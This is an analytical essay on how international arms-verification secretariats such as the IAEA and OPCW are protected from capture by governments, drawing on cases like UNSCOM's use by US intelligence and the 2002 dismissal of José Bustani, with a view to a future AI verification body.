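# How international verification secretariats are kept independent, and what an AI verification body would need

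## What verification secretariats do and how they can be captured

A verification secretariat is the permanent international staff that collects and assesses evidence on whether states comply with a treaty. The secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Governments cite the secretariats' findings when they argue for sanctions or for leaving a state alone.

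The secretariat makes a technical judgment about what the evidence shows, and member states keep the political decision about how to respond. Capture happens when a state, a company or another interested party gains steady influence over the technical judgment. Governments that wanted to check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI would need a similar staff, and the companies that train the models would have their own reasons to pressure it.

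### Conference, council and secretariat

Most treaty organisations with inspectors have the same basic structure. All member states meet in a conference, usually once a year, and a smaller group of them, called a council or a board, supervises the work between conferences. The secretariat, led by a Director-General, consists of international civil servants, who answer to the organisation and not to their home governments.

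Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the OPCW's structure. The Conference adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council has 41 members, and substantive decisions need the support of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. Fourteen members can therefore block a decision by voting no or abstaining. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so states with much to inspect are well represented on the body that supervises the inspectors.

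The IAEA also favors technologically advanced states. Under its Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors gives ten seats to the members most advanced in atomic technology, and one to the most advanced member in each region those ten leave out. The General Conference elects another 22 members. The Director-General works under the Board's authority and control.

Under both treaties, the secretariat reports suspected violations and a separate body decides on them, though the division of work differs slightly. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director-General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and reports any it finds to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. At the OPCW, the secretariat tells the Executive Council about doubts it could not resolve with the state concerned. The Council consults that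 state, can ask it to fix the problem by a set date, and refers the most serious cases to the UN.

### Five bodies

The IAEA, based in Vienna, was founded in 1957 and has two jobs that are in tension. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and it applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The OPCW, based in The Hague, began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. It oversees the destruction of declared stockpiles. It also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may be able to make weapons too.

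The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, also in Vienna, serves a treaty that opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The Commission already runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, oceans and air for signs of explosions, including radioactive traces. It sends members the data and analysis, but under the treaty the states themselves make the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear test. This takes some pressure off the staff but makes their findings weaker.

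The two inspection commissions for Iraq had no conference of members. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to help the IAEA with the nuclear side. By the United Nations' account, UNSCOM spent about $25–30 million a year in cash, most of it ultimately Iraq's money, and governments lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice as much. Most of its resources therefore came from other states, which had a strong interest in the outcome. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inspected sites in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion in March 2003. The Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

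### From the declaration to the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the OPCW's general rules for inspections. Special rules replace some of them for particular kinds of inspection, but the general rules set out the sequence of steps, and nearly every step gives someone a chance to influence the inspection.

Verification starts with declarations. Each member declares its weapons and relevant factories, and the secretariat compiles the declarations. The state under inspection therefore provides the first account of what there is to inspect, and the easiest way to distort the result is to leave out a building. Iraq had to list its prohibited weapons within 15 days of the Security Council's resolution. It made its initial declaration on 18 April 1991, according to the United Nations' *Chronology of Main Events*, and denied having a biological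 weapons programme, according to CNN's *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. Iraq dropped that denial in 1995.

Member states set the number of inspections, both of weapons destruction and of industry, when the Conference adopts the programme of work, according to the OPCW's website. A government that wants fewer inspections can argue for a smaller budget without mentioning any particular site.

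Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat sends every member the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors, and a member has 30 days to refuse any of them without giving a reason. A member can also reject an inspector it accepted earlier, with the rejection taking effect after 30 days, but it cannot remove an inspector from a team once it has been notified of that team's inspection. The Director-General can propose more names and, if refusals hamper the work, take the problem to the Executive Council, where the refusing state may have a seat. By contrast, the monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in October 1991 obliged Iraq to accept UNSCOM's personnel unconditionally. Iraq called the plan unlawful, according to the United Nations' chronology.

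The notice of an inspection names the site, the inspectors and the hour of arrival. The host must bring the team to the site within 12 hours of its landing, and the facility's staff may then brief it for up to three hours. So up to 15 hours can pass between the team's landing and its first look at a building, in addition to the notice period.

The team brings its own instruments, which the secretariat keeps and calibrates. But the instruments must be on a list that the Conference has approved, and the host may examine them at the border and turn back any that do not fit the approved description. If the inspectors need a device they did not bring, they can ask to use the host's, but their measurements then depend on equipment owned by the inspected party.

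Inspectors choose what to look at on site and may read the records, but the host's representatives take the photographs that inspectors ask for. The representatives also take the samples while inspectors watch, unless both sides have agreed beforehand that the inspectors may do it, and the host keeps duplicates. The representatives sit in on interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant. These rules help a plant protect its trade secrets and give a state a way to contest a false alarm, but they also mean that an employee who knows something damaging has to say it in front of his own government.

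At least two designated laboratories must analyse any samples sent off-site. These are national laboratories that the secretariat has approved. The Director-General certifies them and chooses which ones work on each case. Because at least two laboratories analyse the samples, a single falsified result will probably show up as a discrepancy, so anyone trying to corrupt the analysis has a reason to influence which laboratories are chosen.

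Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, the team leader gives the host state signed preliminary findings, and the host countersigns to show that it has taken note of them. The inspectors then have ten days to write a factual final report, to which an inspector who disagrees may attach a separate observation. The state's comments go into an annex, but it has no right to rewrite the findings.

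The report and comments reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General asks the state to clarify them. If the clarification does not remove them, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay. This looks like the most vulnerable step in the process, because one official judges whether an explanation is good enough and the report is confidential. A Director-General under pressure could accept a weak explanation without changing the inspectors' report.

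### Independence on paper and independence in practice

Governments create a staff that may one day report against them mostly because accusations of cheating carry little weight when they come from a rival. Third parties know that the accuser has interests of its own. A finding by people whom neither side controls is harder to dismiss, and it can also clear a state that has been falsely accused. Every member gains from a secretariat that nobody controls, though each would gain a little more if it alone were in control.

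The second wish tends to grow once the organisation exists. Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), describes a problem of time inconsistency. States think about their shared benefits before they found an organisation, but afterwards unforeseen events give them reasons to use it for narrower ends. In verification, for example, a government might want to shield an ally or get inspectors into a rival's military sites.

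Independence therefore has to mean two things. Independence on paper is the set of rules that protect the secretariat, such as fixed terms of office and a ban on outside instructions. Independence in practice depends on whether staff reach their conclusions without interference and whether governments let them. Scholars were slow to examine either kind. In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) complained that their field relied on the idea without having defined or measured it.

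Lall expects only a weak link between the two. No court or police force enforces an international organisation's rules. Changing them usually takes a large majority, so a state that finds them inconvenient is more likely to go round them than to amend them. Lall still expects some link because breaking the rules does some damage to a state's reputation. In an early example, OPCW members were barred from seeking to influence the Director-General, yet in April 2002 the Conference, at the instigation of the United States, dismissed José Bustani from the post three years before his term was due to end, as the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* recounts.

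Lall judges an international organisation's formal independence by whether its officials set the agenda, whether a single state can veto decisions, and whether it has income from sources other than states. The OPCW does well on the first two criteria, since its secretariat drafts the programme and budget and both governing organs can decide by majority vote. It does badly on the third, because the Chemical Weapons Convention makes member states pay the costs. These criteria were designed to assess independence in policy-making, however, and how well a secretariat meets them does not determine whether it reports its inspection findings truthfully.

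Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, draws on data for 54 institutions and concludes that formal rules give limited protection, least of all against powerful states. The Bustani case fits this conclusion, but it deserves somewhat less weight here because the performance ratings come from donor governments, which are themselves interested members, and the detailed case studies concern food and health agencies. Lall also argues that technical complexity protects officials because governments cannot easily follow what they do. The opposite may be true for inspectors. The IAEA's strongest members have weapons laboratories, satellites and intelligence services, and on some questions they know more than the secretariat does.

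There is also a case for letting strong states have some influence. *Limits of Expertise* (2026), a working paper, models an expert agency inside an international organisation and finds that, in extreme cases, the agency's expertise can drive the most powerful member to leave. The other members then do better by giving that state some extra power. The model concerns agencies that recommend projects, so it applies only loosely to inspection, but the reserved seats on the IAEA's Board look like a bargain of this sort. Other scholars, including Roland Vaubel, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, have argued in different ways that the danger lies with the staff, who use their control of information to escape oversight by their creators and pursue their own aims. Lall's work is partly a reply to them, and he thinks that interference by states does more harm. Even if he is right on average, a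 secretariat that nobody can check could hide its own mistakes.

### The routes of capture

An interested party, inside or outside the secretariat, can reach the technical judgment in these ways:

1. Instructions. A government tells its own nationals on the staff what to find, or what to pass back. This is easier with people on loan who expect to return to a government job. UNSCOM relied heavily on such people, and it ended amid charges that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq.
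2. The head of the secretariat. Governments bargain over the appointment, dangle a second term, or force the Director-General out.
3. Inspectors. Members press for the hiring of their own candidates, and a state due for inspection refuses those it fears.
4. Money. A large payer pays late or stops paying, or ties extra money to the work it favours. The OPCW has gone through a cash crisis in 2026.
5. Information. States with intelligence services choose which leads to share, and secrecy duties can keep staff from revealing what they know.
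6. Laboratories. The government that owns a laboratory has a hold on the people who analyse the samples.
7. Equipment. Whoever built, supplied or hosts a monitoring device may be able to alter what it reports.
8. Legal threats and seizures. Police can arrest an inspector or search a bag. In September 1991 Iraqi officials confiscated documents from IAEA inspectors who had found evidence of a nuclear weapons effort, according to the United Nations.
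9. The mandate. Members can confine the staff to establishing that an attack took place, with no authority to name the attacker, or can let that authority lapse.
10. The secretariat's own managers and experts. They may suppress a colleague's finding or push a favoured conclusion, and rules that keep governments out can make this harder to detect.

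## The ban on taking instructions from governments

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. The IAEA Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW, repeat the ban almost word for word for their own staff. All three texts also forbid member states to try to influence the staff in their work.

| Text | Staff may not seek or receive instructions from | Staff answer to | Member states undertake |
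| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Charter, Article 100 | any government or other authority outside the UN | the UN only | to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence them |
| IAEA Statute, Article VII | any source outside the IAEA | the IAEA, with the Director-General under the Board's control | the same, without the word "exclusively" |
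| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII, paragraphs 46 and 47 | any government or other source outside the OPCW | the Conference and the Executive Council only | the same as in the Charter |

A company is plainly a "source" of instructions, but a lawyer could argue that it is not an "authority". The two inspection treaties use "source", so their wording protects better against pressure from industry.

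The ban covers governments acting alone, but they may give orders collectively through the governing organs, and at the IAEA most Board decisions need only a simple majority. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that member states fund the agency and instruct the Director-General under Article VII, but that the secretariat must still remain impartial. None of the three articles exempts technical findings from such instructions, so a majority that dictated a conclusion would not clearly breach the ban.

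### Who can enforce each duty

The head of the secretariat enforces the ban among staff. UN staff swear not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and so does the IAEA's Director-General. A breach is a disciplinary matter. In a 1980s case from the UN's record of practice under Article 100, an official gave colleagues an unofficial draft of a government's proposal without telling them where it came from. The Secretary-General censured him in writing for letting a delegation use him as a channel. The UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard employment disputes between the UN and its staff until 2009, upheld the censure.

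The UN's lawyers were equally strict about favours from governments. In 1987 they advised that a staff member could not accept the French Legion of Honour until after leaving the UN, even for earlier work for the staff member's own government.

No one has comparable power over a government. Administrative tribunals hear employees' claims against their organisation, but not claims against states. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, by a two-thirds vote, and the OPCW's Conference can act against members that breach the Convention. These remedies are political and depend on the votes of other governments, some of which may want to keep influencing their own nationals on the staff.

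In the late 1980s the Secretary-General complained that governments were making their nationals on the UN staff pay exit taxes, work-permit fees and contributions to emergency relief, which he saw as a way of taking part of their UN salaries. The United States, as host of the UN's headquarters, restricted the travel of officials of certain nationalities. The General Assembly noted both practices with concern and called on states to respect the staff's independence. But when a host state wanted to conscript one of its own citizens who worked for the UN's commission for Western Asia, the UN's Legal Counsel found no legal ground to object.

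### The Chinese verbatim reporters

An employee can, however, sue the organisation for giving in to a government. The UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482*, from May 1990, concerned Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, three Chinese verbatim reporters, who transcribed UN meetings. They had passed a competitive examination in 1984 and received five-year contracts that described them as on secondment from the Chinese government, meaning lent by an employer that expects them back.

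In 1989 their department recommended them for appointments that would lead to permanent posts. The personnel office instead asked the Chinese mission to extend the loans by two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and promised to propose successors. Qiu and Yao had taken part in protests over their government's treatment of the student demonstrations in Beijing, and Zhou said recent events in China made him fear for his safety if he went back. All three said they had refused to hand over their UN salaries to the Chinese government.

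In defending its decision to let the three reporters go, the UN argued that Chinese delegates had to be able to trust the people who recorded their words and that political animosity would disrupt the unit. It also argued that permanent posts would upset a system that rotated staff through a UN language course in Beijing. The Tribunal found that nobody had complained about the reporters' work or conduct, and it dismissed the claim of harm to the Beijing course as speculation.

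The case depended on whether the reporters were really on loan. Under the Tribunal's earlier rulings, a secondment needs written terms that all parties have accepted, and the employee must have a right to return to the old job. The UN could not produce such terms, and Zhou had never had a job before he began his training. The Secretary-General was therefore free to consult China but not to defer to it, and he had breached Article 100 by deferring. The Tribunal ordered permanent appointments for all three. If the Secretary-General chose to pay compensation instead, each was to receive three years' net base salary, a year more than the Tribunal's usual maximum.

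The reporters' victory had limits. The Secretary-General could compensate them instead of reinstating them. The Tribunal did not rule on the salaries they said they had been made to surrender, because they had not first raised that claim with the Secretary-General. Foreign employees who lost their UN jobs also lost the right to stay in the United States, so a government that blocked a contract could put its critics at risk of having to go home.

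The reasoning also helps governments that arrange secondments properly, because the Secretary-General must take the home government's decision into account when a secondment is genuine. This gives the government a lawful hold over the official's career. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment, renounced all ties with his government some months before his UN appointment expired, according to *Decisions of Administrative Tribunals of the United Nations and related intergovernmental organizations*. The UN did not renew the appointment. The Tribunal ruled against him in 1984, and the International Court of Justice let the ruling stand in 1987.

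### Staff on loan

Governments also lend the UN specialists it does not hire, known as gratis personnel. The IAEA, whose safeguards department has used such specialists for decades, calls them cost-free experts. They work in the secretariat while a member state pays for them. The ban is hard to apply to these people. Some sign a staff contract and take the oath, but others remain employees of their own government, which is entitled to instruct them.

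The UN had 442 staff on loan in October 1996, not counting established categories such as interns and associate experts, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). Of these, 141 worked on peacekeeping, 112 for UNSCOM and 87 for the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Tanzania's delegate, speaking for the developing countries and China, warned that the practice could be the beginning of the end of the UN's international character. He said some of the staff on loan ran units of the secretariat without being fully accountable to it.

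He also objected that only rich states could afford to lend people. The 132 developing countries had supplied one of the 63 people on loan to the two criminal tribunals. At the next meeting, Japan's delegate also wanted the UN's own staff to carry out the work its members had mandated.

The Dutch delegate defended the practice on behalf of the European Union. He argued that lent staff filled gaps during lengthy recruitment and that prosecutors at the criminal tribunals could not have achieved their results without them. He opposed any cap on the share of lent staff in a unit and said UNSCOM should be able to keep relying on them.

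The developing countries largely won this dispute. The UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) established that the UN should not seek lent staff for financial reasons. It allowed two exceptions, for very specialised expertise over a limited period and for urgent temporary help with new mandates. That December, the UN's *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) counted 204 remaining staff of the disputed kind, and the Secretary-General planned to release those outside the exceptions by the end of 1999. A later General Assembly resolution asked for reports every two years on the nationality and functions of lent staff.

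The drop from 442 to 204 lent staff overstates the change. The humanitarian office moved most of its lent staff into a permitted category, and UNSCOM does not appear in the December table. A United Nations report with figures for September 1998 lists UNSCOM's people in the permitted category too, alongside interns and associate experts. The two offices accounted for 176 of the 442, so relabelling probably explains much of the fall. The reform therefore did not affect the UN's weapons inspectors, whose work gave governments the strongest motive to interfere.

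### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The Secretary-General set up UNSCOM under a Security Council resolution (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1995), so it was formally a UN body. But it had to begin inspections within weeks of its creation in 1991, and most people who could recognise a nerve-agent plant or a missile test stand worked for armed forces or weapons laboratories. Many of the experts it borrowed came from the United States, Britain and other countries that had just fought Iraq.

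UNSCOM also depended on governments for information about where Iraq was hiding documents and equipment. The United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for UNSCOM, and national intelligence services passed on leads. By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was investigating the concealment itself. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led much of this work, cooperated with Israeli and other intelligence services. Inspectors carried radio scanners to record the communications of Iraqi security units they suspected of moving hidden material, and foreign intelligence services helped decode the recordings.

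In January 1999 *The Washington Post*, *The Boston Globe* and *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work for its own ends. UNSCOM had remote cameras at Iraqi sites and sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. In March, Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American agents had hidden listening equipment in this system and used it for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge.

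UNSCOM could defend its use of the scanners, because it had agreed to them and was trying to find weapons. But it was wrong to rely on governments to process the recordings, because they could then decide how much to tell it. The hidden equipment is much harder to excuse, since Iraq's ordinary military communications had little to do with UNSCOM's mandate. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM at the time, denied that it had spied for the United States.

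If Gellman's account is right, Americans on UN teams were taking orders from the US government. Article 100 offered no remedy, because the UN did not employ them and no tribunal could hear a case against the United States.

The reports badly damaged UNSCOM's standing. Iraq had long accused it of espionage and had expelled its American inspectors for a time in late 1997. The reports made the accusation credible to others. Inspections had already stopped, because UNSCOM had withdrawn in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, and Iraq had refused to let it return. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia was already calling for Butler's removal, and the Security Council spent much of 1999 negotiating a replacement for UNSCOM.

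### UNMOVIC's staff

The Security Council adopted resolution 1284 in December 1999, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. It required that UNMOVIC's staff be regarded as international civil servants under Article 100 and come from the broadest possible range of countries. Hans Blix, a Swede who had headed the IAEA for 16 years, hired them on UN contracts paid for with Iraqi oil revenue. He accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return.

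The change made experienced staff harder to recruit. A weapons designer on loan keeps a salary, a pension and a post at home, but may lose all of them by taking a short UN contract. Some of UNSCOM's most experienced people did not return, and UNMOVIC had to train newcomers in courses lasting a few weeks. In 2002 American critics, some of them former inspectors, complained that too few of the new staff had worked on real weapons programmes. UNMOVIC had almost three years to prepare before its first inspections, and a new body might have less time. To ease the shortage, UNMOVIC also kept a roster of trained people who stayed in their ordinary jobs until called, but this meant some inspectors would return to employers at home, including governments.

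It is hard to tell how much the lost expertise mattered. UNMOVIC reported finding no stockpiles or active weapons programmes, though it said many questions remained open. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, a much larger American-led search after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles. UNMOVIC's findings had been closer to the truth than the claims of the American and British governments, which had far more experts. But finding a hidden programme would have been harder, and nobody knows whether UNMOVIC could have done it. UNSCOM's borrowed specialists helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995, when they pressed Iraq to explain tonnes of imported growth medium for bacteria.

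### Is the ban only symbolic?

The ban has real effects inside organisations, although no court enforces it against governments and a powerful government ignored its spirit in Iraq. In the Chinese reporters' case, the breach of Article 100 was a ground for overturning the Secretary-General's decision. In Bustani's case against the OPCW, the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal relied on paragraph 46 when it held that he was an international civil servant with a right to sue.

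Organisations also have to pay what the tribunals award. In the early 1950s the United States pressed the UN to remove American staff suspected of communist sympathies, and the UN Administrative Tribunal awarded compensation to several whom the Secretary-General had dismissed. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse on any grounds to pay such an award. In its 1954 opinion, reproduced on WorldCourts, the Court answered that the Assembly could not. A Secretary-General who gives in to a government therefore runs a legal and financial risk, and one who wants to refuse can cite that risk to the government.

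The protection covers only staff who resist government instructions and lose something as a result, such as a contract or a promotion. An inspector who quietly softens a report to please his government, or a technician on loan from a government who follows its orders, has no grievance to bring, so the case won't reach a tribunal.

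## Choosing, keeping and removing the head of the secretariat

A government that cannot give orders to inspectors can still try to influence the Director-General, who hires the staff, assigns the work and passes the findings to the governing organs. Governments can apply pressure through the Director-General's appointment, renewal or dismissal, and they can also offer the prospect of a better job elsewhere.

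### How the heads get the job

| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who nominates | Member states | Member states | States that have signed the treaty |
| Who decides | The 35-member Board appoints and the General Conference approves | The 41-member Executive Council recommends and the Conference appoints | All the signatories, meeting as the Preparatory Commission |
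| Majority | Two-thirds of the Board, by secret ballot | Two-thirds of all Council members, then consensus in the Conference or two-thirds of the votes for and against | Consensus, or two-thirds of the votes for and against |
| Term | Four years | Four years | Four years |
| Limit | None | Two terms | Two terms once the treaty is in force |

At the IAEA, the Board's chair begins with informal consultations and non-binding straw polls, hoping members will agree on one candidate. If they do not, the Board holds secret ballots and drops the weakest candidate after each round, according to Global Memo's *IAEA Contest Follows Amano's Sudden Passing*. InDepthNews reports that if nobody reaches two-thirds, the chair reopens nominations for two weeks, and the original candidates may stand again. A candidate needs 24 votes from the 35-member Board, so any 12 governments can keep a candidate out.

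The rules say little about whom the Board should look for. In 1990 the General Conference asked the Board to adopt a policy on the appointment. In the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991), the Board's chairman reported a widely held view that the best person should get the job, "having regard, of course, to all the prevailing circumstances", which leaves plenty of room for bargaining.

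The 2019 contest began when Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who had led the agency since 2009, died in office in July. The United States wanted a successor by September, but other governments wanted more time, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog to have new chief in place by January* (2019). Four candidates came forward. Cornel Feruta of Romania was already the agency's acting head. Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, had the support of the United States and Brazil from the start, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The others were Slovakia's chief nuclear regulator and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, who still headed the test-ban organisation.

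Feruta led Grossi by 17 votes to 16 once only the two of them remained (IAEA 2019). Grossi led the next ballot by 20 to 14, which was still too few to win, and then won by 24 to 10 on 29 October. By then, at least seven governments had stopped voting for Feruta. The Board appointed Grossi by acclamation the next day, and he took office on 3 December after the General Conference approved the choice.

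The ambassadors voted one at a time in a sealed room, watched by two lawyers, according to Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world's top nuclear peacekeeper*. Secrecy lets a small state vote against a powerful state's favourite without being punished. It also keeps outsiders from knowing which governments changed sides or what a candidate promised them.

The OPCW's Conference appointed Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland on 27 November 2025, and she took over in July 2026, according to TASS (2026). Her predecessor, the Spanish diplomat Fernando Arias, had served the maximum of eight years. Because of the limit, the members knew when they would need a successor, and they chose her about eight months ahead.

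The two-term limit in the test-ban treaty does not yet apply. In 2021 Zerbo, who had led the organisation since 2013, sought a third term, but the members chose Robert Floyd of Australia.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the Conference renewed it by acclamation until 12 May 2005. The OPCW later argued that some members already had doubts about his management and had accepted him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that a year was plenty of time to find one, since the members had found his successor in two months.

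On 28 February 2002 the American ambassador to the OPCW gave Bustani a list of criticisms and asked him to resign. The US government accused him of negligence, poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani and his supporters said the United States wanted him out because he had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have led to OPCW inspections there while the United States was making its case for war.

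When he refused to go, the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council on 21 March. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed 28 votes, so it failed. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which voted on 22 April to dismiss him immediately, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

The different voting rules help to explain the different results. The Council's majority is counted from all its members, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against. In the Conference, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting (Stanič 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*). Abstentions do not count there, so the motion passed with 87 per cent, although fewer than half of the 98 delegations that voted or abstained had supported it.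 Under the Council's rule, the motion would have needed 67 votes even if only these 98 states and the two that were absent had been counted. Governments that did not want to offend either side could abstain and let the dismissal go through.

Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW argued that the Tribunal had no power to hear it because the head of the staff was not a staff member and the Conference's decision was political, not administrative. It also objected that Bustani had skipped the internal appeals body. The Tribunal rejected all three arguments. On the third, it pointed out that the appeals body had worked under Bustani's authority and that his successor would have made the final decision on any appeal.

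The judges accepted that the special session was lawful and that the Conference had broad powers. But they held that the independence of international civil servants is an essential guarantee for both the officials and the organisations, and that a fixed term helps protect the independence of the head. If the members who appoint a Director-General could also end the appointment at will, the Director-General would be exposed to pressure and political change.

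The Tribunal said grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to defend themselves effectively before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American charges, but only before the governments that were about to vote. The Conference's decision mentioned no specific charge, only a lack of confidence in him.

Bustani also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The Tribunal found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, but it did not rule on the alleged threat because it had already found the dismissal unlawful.

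In July 2003 the Tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his salary and most of his allowances up to May 2005, less any severance he had received. It added €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 for costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he said he would give to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. He had not asked for his job back, and by then his successor had held it for about a year. The money came from the OPCW, so the states that had voted to keep him bore part of the cost.

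### Did the Tribunal overstep?

The OPCW's strongest argument was that the Conference was its highest political body and had made a political choice. It cited an earlier case in which the same Tribunal had declined to review a resolution by the governing conference of the International Telecommunication Union. In *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, Klabbers (2004) argues that the Tribunal took a shortcut by treating a highly political decision as if it had no political content, without admitting this. He calls this "constitutionalism in disguise", meaning that a staff tribunal had set legal limits on what member states may do together.

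The Tribunal's answer was that a decision to end one person's contract is an administrative decision even when the reasons for it are political. This seems right to me as a matter of employment law, because a governing organ could otherwise break any contract by

 putting it to a vote. The OPCW suggested that Bustani could have tried negotiation or arbitration, but the same governments would have had to agree to either.

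A harder objection is that the ruling leaves members with few options when a head is merely bad at the job. Poor management is not grave misconduct, so they would have to wait for the term to end. That can take up to four years, a long time for a body that may have to inspect a suspected weapons site at short notice. But members can still ignore the ruling and remove a Director-General at the fairly low cost of the remaining salary.

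None of the three organisations has dismissed its head since, and the next three Directors-General of the OPCW each served eight years. The judgment may have deterred governments, or they may have got on better with the people they chose.

### The pull of another term

A government that wants to remove the head can also wait for the term to end and refuse a renewal. It needs no reason, and the official has no broken contract to take to a tribunal. Klabbers gives the example of Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the United States denied a second term as UN Secretary-General in 1996 by veto. No state has a veto in the three verification bodies, but 12 members of the IAEA's Board or 14 members of the OPCW's Council can block a candidate, so a head who wants to stay has a reason to avoid upsetting any group of that size.

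The IAEA Statute sets no limit on the number of terms its head can serve, so the pressure of seeking renewal never ends. The United States tried to use renewal against Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who had led the agency since 1997. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Both findings undercut the American case for war. He was also more cautious about accusing Iran than the United States wanted.

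When Mohamed ElBaradei sought a third term as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, American officials argued that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two. In December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that the US government had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to remove him. But no rival candidate came forward, and few allies joined the campaign against him. The United States gave up in June 2005, and the agency's Board of Governors reappointed him without a vote. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

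The two-term principle was reasonable, but the United States applied it selectively. It did not object when Amano got a third term in 2017, which HSToday's *IAEA Appoints New Director General* (2019) records. A limit written into the Statute would have applied to both Amano and his predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, and nobody could have used it to punish one of them for his findings.

ElBaradei's case also suggests that a head can defy the most powerful member and keep the job, at least if enough other governments approve. It is weaker evidence about officials who soften their reports to avoid such a fight, since outsiders would not hear about such cases.

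Amano's election shows how much a candidate may have to promise. In early 2009 neither he nor his South African rival, Abdul Minty, could win a consensus, according to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (*09UNVIEVIENNA94*, 2009). The Board's chair scheduled a ballot for March, leaving time to reopen nominations if it failed. It did, and Amano won only in July.

That October, before Amano took office, the American mission in Vienna sent Washington another cable, which *The Guardian* published in 2010. According to the cable, he had told the ambassador that he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's suspected weapons work.

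The cable is good evidence of what the ambassador thought he had heard, but diplomats like to report successes, and a new head may tell every large member what it wants to hear. Amano's record is mixed. In November 2011 his secretariat published a detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work, which ElBaradei had chosen not to publish, and critics took this as proof of bias. But after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Amano continued to report that Iran was within the deal's main limits until it began to exceed them in July 2019, which was awkward for Washington. Even so, Iran could cite the cable against every unwelcome finding, whether or not Amano had ever changed one.

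### Running for the next job

Even with term limits, a head can still be influenced by the prospect of a next job. Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General on 26 November 2025, while he still had about two years left in his term at the IAEA. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. All five have nuclear weapons and sit on the IAEA's Board. Several have strong views on what the agency should report about Iran and Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia occupies.

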